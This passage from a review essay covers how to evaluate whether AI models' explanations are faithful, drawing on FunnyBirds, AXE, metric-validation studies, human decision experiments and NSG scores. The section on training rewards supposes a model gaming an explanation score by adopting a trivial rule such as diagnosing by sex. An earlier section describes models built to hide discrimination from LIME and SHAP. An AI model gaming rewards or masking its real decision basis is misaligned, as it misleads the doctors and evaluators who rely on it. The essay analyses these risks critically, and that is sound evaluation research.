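Another way to get a reference for a model's reasons is to build data in which removing a feature is easy and harmless. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues started from FunnyBirds, an existing collection of artificial bird pictures. Each bird has a beak, eyes, feet, a tail, wings and a body, and the combination determines its species. The researchers reduced the birds to silhouettes and trained a classifier on them.

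To find out how much the wings matter for one picture, they delete the wings and run the classifier again. If *f* is the classifier's output and x∖S_j is the picture without part *j*, the importance of that part is:

g_j = f(x) − f(x∖S_j)

Deletion tests on text can produce unnatural inputs. The bird pictures avoid this problem because some of the training pictures also have missing parts. The reference measures what influenced the classifier's output, so it doesn't depend on the classifier being right. The researchers made a second dataset by tracing the birds' outlines and turning them into time series. The classifier for this dataset was mediocre, but its mistakes did not invalidate the comparison.

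None of the explanation methods came close to the reference on the silhouettes, where the best similarity score was 0.38 out of 1. On the time series, the best method scored 0.52, while KernelSHAP, a widely used way of estimating Shapley values, scored 0.007.

On a third dataset, a table with three numerical features, a method that computes the gradient scored 0.98. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as a feature changes. The high score follows largely from the set-up, because the researchers had defined importance as the change in output when a feature drops by one-hundredth of its range, which is almost the same quantity.

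This suggests a limit of the whole approach. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues criticise other evaluations for checking only whether an explanation reproduces the model's output, yet their own reference is also a change in output. That reference is very clean, but it would not distinguish models A and C. Redundant clues cause the same problem as in deletion tests. If either the beak or the tail is enough to recognise a bird, both get an importance of zero.

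The approach requires a purpose-built dataset and a new classifier for each kind of data. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues have applied it to images, time series and tables, but not to language, and they warn that artificial data may not reflect the complexity of real applications.

### Scoring without a reference explanation

Rawal and colleagues try to do without reference explanations altogether. They work with tables of data and with explanations that rank features by importance, and they propose three principles for any score:

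- **Local contextualization:** the score should not always prefer the same explanation for every input.
- **Model relativism:** it should not always prefer the same explanation for every model.
- **On-manifold evaluation:** it should not depend on how the model treats artificial inputs unlike the real data.

Model relativism rules out the common practice of checking whether a heatmap covers the "correct" part of an image, because that part is the same for every model. The on-manifold principle is a criticism of deletion tests and similar methods. Many explanation methods alter inputs, and Rawal and colleagues argue that a score also computed by altering inputs will favour explanations built on the same assumptions.

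Their own method, AXE, takes the few features that an explanation ranks highest and hides the rest. It then finds the records in the dataset most similar on those features, and predicts the model's answer from the answers the model gave for those records. Suppose an explanation of the man's "no" names only his age. AXE might look up the five patients closest to him in age. If the model answered "no" for most of them, AXE predicts "no", which is correct. The score is the share of correct predictions over the dataset. AXE doesn't use the outside labels or need ground truth for the model's reasons, but it still uses the model's answers as reference answers.

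The researchers tested AXE on models that discriminated by sex or race but were designed so that LIME or SHAP would attribute their predictions to a decoy feature. AXE scored the true explanation above the false one in all ten comparisons. For one model on German credit data, the explanation naming the protected characteristic scored 1.00 and the one naming the decoy scored 0.68. Two other metrics, which alter the inputs, failed in three and seven of the ten comparisons.

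AXE takes little computation because it needs just one recorded answer per record. Its weakness is that a feature can predict the model's answer without influencing it. For example, an explanation of the health score that named BMI would do fairly well, although BMI isn't used to calculate it. Using only real data is also a limitation. If the hospital's records contain nobody under 50 with high cholesterol, AXE will give "age" a high score for model B, and the principle rules out testing the model on an invented patient of that kind, which would show that the high score is misleading.

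### Testing the tests

With so many imperfect scores available, researchers have started to test the scores themselves. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) introduced a measure called diagnosticity. Given two explanations *u* and *v*, where *u* is known to be more faithful, it is the probability that a metric *F* also ranks *u* higher:

D(F) = P(u ≻_F v | u ≻ v)

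It is difficult to know which explanation is more faithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, solve this by creating a real version of the two-rule example. They edit a language model's stored information so that one version has Berlin as the capital of France and another has London. Both versions should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital of France. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is then faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second, although their answers match.

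Seven metrics were tested on two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The table shows how often three of the metrics scored the faithful explanation higher, with Qwen's result first.

| Metric | Checking facts | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, for explanations after the answer | 55.4% / 54.0% | 34.5% / 89.8% | 55.1% / 46.6% | 47.5% / 56.0% |
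| Paraphrase the reasoning and see whether the answer holds | 56.1% / 56.3% | 56.1% / 50.9% | 60.9% / 58.1% | 51.0% / 53.5% |
| Replace the reasoning with dots and see whether the answer changes | 82.4% / 28.0% | 55.4% / 55.1% | 43.2% / 26.6% | 51.5% / 47.0% |

Paraphrasing was the most reliable metric, but it scored only slightly better than chance, which is 50%. On the multi-step questions, no metric did significantly better than chance.

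A test that inserts a random word and checks whether the explanation mentions it scored 0% throughout, but that score makes the test look worse than it is. The test gives only a pass or a fail, so both explanations in a pair can easily get the same result, and Zaman and Srivastava count a tie as a failure. Breaking ties at random would have raised the score to about 50%, which is no better than chance. When they replaced pass-or-fail results with changes in probability for four other metrics, the scores rose sharply, which supports the argument by Siegel and colleagues for using probabilities.

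The method depends on the edits working. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava edited the models by putting the false facts in the prompt, and wrote the matching explanations themselves. They then checked whether each edited model predicted the supposedly faithful explanation better than the other one. The models nearly always did on the fact-checking task, but less than half the time on the analogy task, probably because they had learned the real capitals too well. This makes CC-SHAP's 89.8% on the analogy task hard to interpret. To validate a metric for the heart-disease model, an evaluator would likewise have to create two versions that answered "no" for different reasons, then verify that each one used its assigned reason.

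## When outside labels are still needed

Even if a perfect test of faithfulness showed that the man's age produced the model's "no", the doctor would still have to decide whether he has heart disease. For that, and for several other uses of explanations, the evaluator needs more than the model's own answers.

### Explanations that a reader can check

Suppose an AI system says that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit, and draws the path. A person can check the answer in seconds by tracing the path, but without it they would have to solve the maze themselves. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses this example to argue that an explanation helps someone decide whether to accept an answer only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer.

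Most explanations don't allow this. In another of their examples, the system wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. Those words may well have produced the answer, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible, and the highlights leave that out. The explanation of the man's "no" has the same weakness. The doctor can confirm that he is in his forties, but that doesn't show the "no" is correct, because some men in their forties have heart disease.

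Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier experiments and recorded whether a person and an AI working as a team did better than either did alone. In five cases the explanation made the answer easy to verify, and the team did better in all five. In 21 of the other 24, the team did not beat its better member. In the remaining three it did, but teams also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results were public, so new experiments would test this pattern more fairly.

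They conclude that verifiability matters more than faithfulness when someone has a single decision to make. If the system had guessed that the maze had an exit and worked out the path afterwards, the drawing would not show how it reached its answer, but the person could still check the answer by tracing the path.

A faithful explanation can also expose a mistake if the reason it reveals is bad enough. If a model diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark on the scan outside the lung, the doctor should distrust the diagnosis. But the patient may still have cancer, so the doctor has to examine the scan from scratch.

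### Decisions with and without explanations

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. Each person made 20 decisions and saw a prediction from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for each one. Three-quarters of the participants also saw an explanation, which was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

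The explanations did not detectably change how accurate people's decisions were. Neutral explanations did make people follow the model more often, but much of the increase came from cases where the model was wrong. The researchers had not planned this last analysis, so it is weaker evidence. An evaluator who measured only how often people accepted the model's answers would have mistaken the increase for a success.

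The effect seems to depend on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) first gave 27 people visual puzzles with a missing panel to infer. Participants were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

A second study with 100 people also found no benefit from explanations on these puzzles. A third, with 80 people, used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and here explanations helped a great deal. The researchers chose ten questions of which the AI had answered six correctly, then measured two things: how often people agreed with the AI when it was right, and how often they found the correct answer when it was wrong. Because the AI was right 60% of the time:

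Accuracy of decisions = 0.6 × agreement + 0.4 × recovery

| What people saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong | Accuracy of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and its probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

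Only the people who read the language model's explanations did better than the AI's own 60%. This fits the argument about verification, because a reader can check each step of a logical argument against the question. It doesn't explain why the experts' explanations helped so much less. Each group had only 20 people. The paper also reports identical test statistics for accuracy and recovery, which suggests a copying error in one of them. Even in the best group, people left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

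Links to sources may help people catch errors that explanations conceal. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites a study by Kim and others in which explanations made people rely more on a language model, while sources helped them reject its wrong answers. But *Show me the evidence* (2026) notes that few people in such studies open the sources.

These results required outside labels, because evaluators cannot otherwise tell justified agreement from misplaced trust. But evaluators should apply the labels across many decisions rather than one at a time. Fok and Weld describe two loan applicants with identical details, one of whom later defaults. If a lender accepts the same AI prediction for both, it makes little sense to call one decision appropriate and the other inappropriate, because the lender had no way to tell the applicants apart.

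### False statements in a faithful explanation

If a model treats an elephant as weighing 1 pound, as in the example from Chen and colleagues, a faithful explanation has to include that false weight. Correcting it to several tonnes would make the explanation true but useless for predicting the model's answer, because a reader would no longer expect the model to favour the tiger.

Nobody is likely to believe that an elephant weighs 1 pound, and readers who see such an absurd figure have reason to distrust the answer. Other claims are harder to judge. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained why it thought the woman in the 1994 census earned more than $50,000, it wrote that the median household income was about $32,000 to $34,000 and that women earned 72 to 76 cents for every dollar men earned in comparable jobs. Mayne and colleagues' prediction test did not check the wage figures. If the model had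 written 52 cents instead of 72, the predictors would probably have made the same guess, because the model had named her occupation as the main factor.

A reader may still remember the figure and use it elsewhere. Madsen and colleagues warn that convincing but wrong self-explanations can create unsupported confidence in a model. Accurate predictions of the model's answers do not prevent this.

Evaluators have to check an explanation's claims about the model differently from its claims about the world. They can test "Her occupation was the dominant factor" by changing the occupation in the input, but they need wage statistics to test "Women earned 72 cents on the dollar."

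Results on whether an explanation matches the model should be kept separate from results on whether the model is correct, because the two kinds of error need different fixes. An explanation that misdescribes the model needs rewriting. But if an explanation accurately describes a false assumption the model makes, the model needs correcting, and rewriting the explanation would only hide the error.

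### Comparing explanations with human reasons

Annotators mark the evidence in a text that supports the outside label. To measure human alignment, Fayyaz and colleagues therefore had each model explain that label rather than its own answer. As a result, many of the explanations were for answers the model had not given, including 69% of those Mistral-7B wrote for the e-SNLI sentence pairs before fine-tuning. Human alignment then measures whether a model can find the evidence a person would cite, which is a useful skill but may have nothing to do with how the model reached its own answer.

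They scored the match with F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of the model's words that the annotators also marked, and recall *R*, the share of the annotators' words that the model found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In the soccer example, the annotators marked "five" and "ten". GPT-4 Turbo chose "children" and "ten", so one of its two words matched one of the annotators' two, and its F1 score was 50%. Llama-3-8B chose "children" and "playing" and scored 0%.

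The table shows Llama-3-8B's results on the sentence pairs before and after fine-tuning. The Input×Gradient method computes each word's importance from the network's internal numbers.

| Source of the words | F1 with human evidence, before | F1, after | Flip rate when blanked out, before | Flip rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own list | 43.1% | 30.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Input×Gradient | 44.6% | 49.2% | 22.7% | 46.0% |
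| Random choice | 26.5% | 26.5% | 18.0% | 28.3% |
| Human annotators | – | – | 24.0% | 51.0% |

Fine-tuning made the model much more accurate, but its own lists agreed less with the human evidence. The lists' flip rate rose but stayed below that of random words.

Randomly chosen words are also a useful baseline for human alignment. On FEVER, a dataset of factual claims, they reached an F1 of 33.9%. The word lists that Llama-3-8B wrote before fine-tuning scored 28.8%, and the two other small models did worse.

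After Llama-3-8B was fine-tuned, blanking out the words that people had marked as reasons for the correct label changed 51% of its answers, more than twice as many as blanking out the words it had listed itself. The human-marked words were thus a better guide to what the model used than its own account. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) suggests that if a problem has one natural solution and the model is competent, the process that people find plausible may also give the most accurate answers. Explanations that imitate people would then be faithful by coincidence. This is least likely when the model makes a mistake, which is when a doctor most needs a faithful account.

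Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found a similar gap in models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks. The models' self-explanations largely agreed with human judgement but did not fully follow the models' decision processes. This supports the distinction that Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) drew in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*. Randl and colleagues suggest that the words a model lists as important are a guess based on its training data.

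Researchers had more success with edited inputs. These often failed to change the model's answer at first, so they generated many candidates at high temperature and kept those that changed it. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so at a success rate of 36%, seven attempts give a 96% chance. The model's own answers are enough to check whether an edit is valid, but people are still needed to judge whether the surviving edits are plausible.

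### A model that always answers "no"

If a model answers "no disease" for every patient, the explanation "I answer no, whatever the description says" is complete and faithful, even though the model misses everyone who is ill.

| | 50 of 100 patients are ill | 5 of 100 patients are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 50% | 95% |
| Ill patients it identifies | 0% | 0% |
| Answers a predictor gets right with the explanation | 100% | 100% |

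NSG does not reveal the problem, because it measures only how much of the possible improvement in predictions the explanation delivers. Suppose a predictor sees the model answer "no" for one patient. Without the explanation, it expects a "yes" for some other patients and predicts 80% of the answers correctly. With the explanation, it predicts all of them correctly, so the useless model gets an NSG of 100%.

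If the predictor instead guesses from the start that the model always answers "no", it is already right every time. The possible improvement is zero, and the calculation becomes:

NSG = (1 − 1) / (1 − 1) = 0/0

The score is undefined when the baseline is perfect and unstable when it is nearly perfect. If a predictor gets 99 of 100 answers right without the explanation and 98 with it, that one extra mistake produces an NSG of −100%. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that scores vary more when there is little room for improvement, and advise evaluators to choose predictors and test inputs with this in mind.

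One of their models, Qwen 3 0.6B, came close to the hypothetical case. It almost always chose the same class, and it had the lowest NSG in the main experiment. The researchers then tried another baseline for the Qwen 3 family, in which the predictor saw neither the explanation nor the model's first answer. Against this baseline, predictions improved more for Qwen 3 0.6B than for any larger Qwen 3 model, because one of its answers revealed so much about the rest.

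Overall accuracy can make a model look better than it is. Qwen 3 0.6B correctly predicted whether breast cancer would return 75.3% of the time, the highest accuracy of any model in the study, ahead of GPT-5.2 at 71.6%. But the cancer did not return in about 70% of the patients in the original records, so a model could do nearly as well by always predicting no recurrence. For a diagnostic model, the evaluator should report sensitivity (the share of ill patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). A model that always answers "no" has 0% sensitivity and 100% specificity.

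### Explanation scores as training rewards

A flawed score does more damage when developers train a model to maximize it. Mayne and colleagues suggest that NSG could serve as a training incentive, but they did not try it. They found that NSG rose during the later stages of training for the open Olmo 3 models, but that training did not reward NSG, so the result doesn't show what would happen if it did.

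If training can change a model's answers as well as its explanations, the model can in theory earn a high NSG by following a simple rule and stating it. For example, it might answer "yes" for every woman and "no" for every man. Predictors would expect medical reasoning and often guess wrong, then get everything right once they read the explanation. The model would earn close to the maximum reward even though its diagnoses were worthless.

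Adding accuracy to the reward helps only if accuracy has enough weight. Suppose the reward is accuracy + λ × NSG, where developers choose λ. On a test where half the patients are ill, a model that always answers "no" can get 0.5 + λ. A model with 80% accuracy and an NSG of 35% gets 0.8 + 0.35λ. The always-"no" model therefore gets the higher reward whenever λ is above about 0.46. Developers could avoid this by freezing the answers and training only the explanations, though the explanations could still contain false statements about the world.

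None of the studies described here tested these arguments by training a model on NSG. The closest evidence comes from *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, which sharply raised deletion scores without changing the classifier's performance on complete texts.

Researchers have tested a reward that does use outside labels. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, wanted explanations that would help people tell whether a person or an AI had written a social media post. The explanations pointed out features to look for but gave no verdict. The training had three stages:

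1. Volunteers made 21,263 decisions about posts with explanations from existing models, and were right 51.3% of the time.
2. The researchers trained a program to predict what people would decide after reading a given post and explanation.
3. They trained an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, to write explanations that made the correct decision more likely according to that program.

If *y* is the outside label, *x* the post and *e* the explanation, the main part of the reward is:

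reward = log p(person decides *y* | *x*, *e*)

The researchers then randomly assigned 1,277 new participants to seven groups. People who saw only the posts were right 50.2% of the time, and those who read the trained explanations were right 63.8%. Accuracy was no higher than 55.2% with any of the five other kinds of explanation, including those from models trained on the accuracy of their own verdicts or on people's preferences between explanations. A second experiment, in which people guessed the party of a speaker in the US Congress, gave a similar result.

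The experiment shows that rewarding correct human decisions can improve them, at least on these tasks. It doesn't show that the explanations became more faithful, because the reward has no term for faithfulness. The explanations may also have worked partly by hinting at the model's answer. For posts written by AI, 81.4% of the trained explanations pointed to features associated with AI writing, compared with less than 40% for every other method. If people were following such hints, they would make mistakes whenever the model misjudged a post. Scoring people's decisions separately on those posts would show how often this happens.

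### Measurements for each purpose

The table also includes the biologist who wants explanations that are true to the data rather than the model.

| Purpose | What to measure against the model's answers | What to measure against an outside standard |
|---|---|---|
| Find out why the model gave an answer | Deletion, editing or prediction tests, scored against the reference answer | Nothing for the score itself, but labels help to choose balanced cases and to report right and wrong answers separately |
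| Help someone accept or reject an answer | How often the person follows the model | Accuracy of the person's decisions with and without the explanation, separately for cases where the model is right and wrong |
| Give readers reliable facts | Nothing | Each factual statement, checked against a trustworthy source |
| Compare explanations with human reasons | Nothing | Overlap with the annotators' evidence when the model explains the true label, compared with random words |
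| Decide whether to use the model at all | Stability of its answers | Accuracy, sensitivity and specificity |
| Learn about a disease from the data | Fidelity, if the explanation comes from a surrogate model | Agreement with causes or associations established independently |
| Train a model on an explanation score | Faithfulness on tests that the reward did not include | Accuracy, sensitivity and factual errors before and after training |
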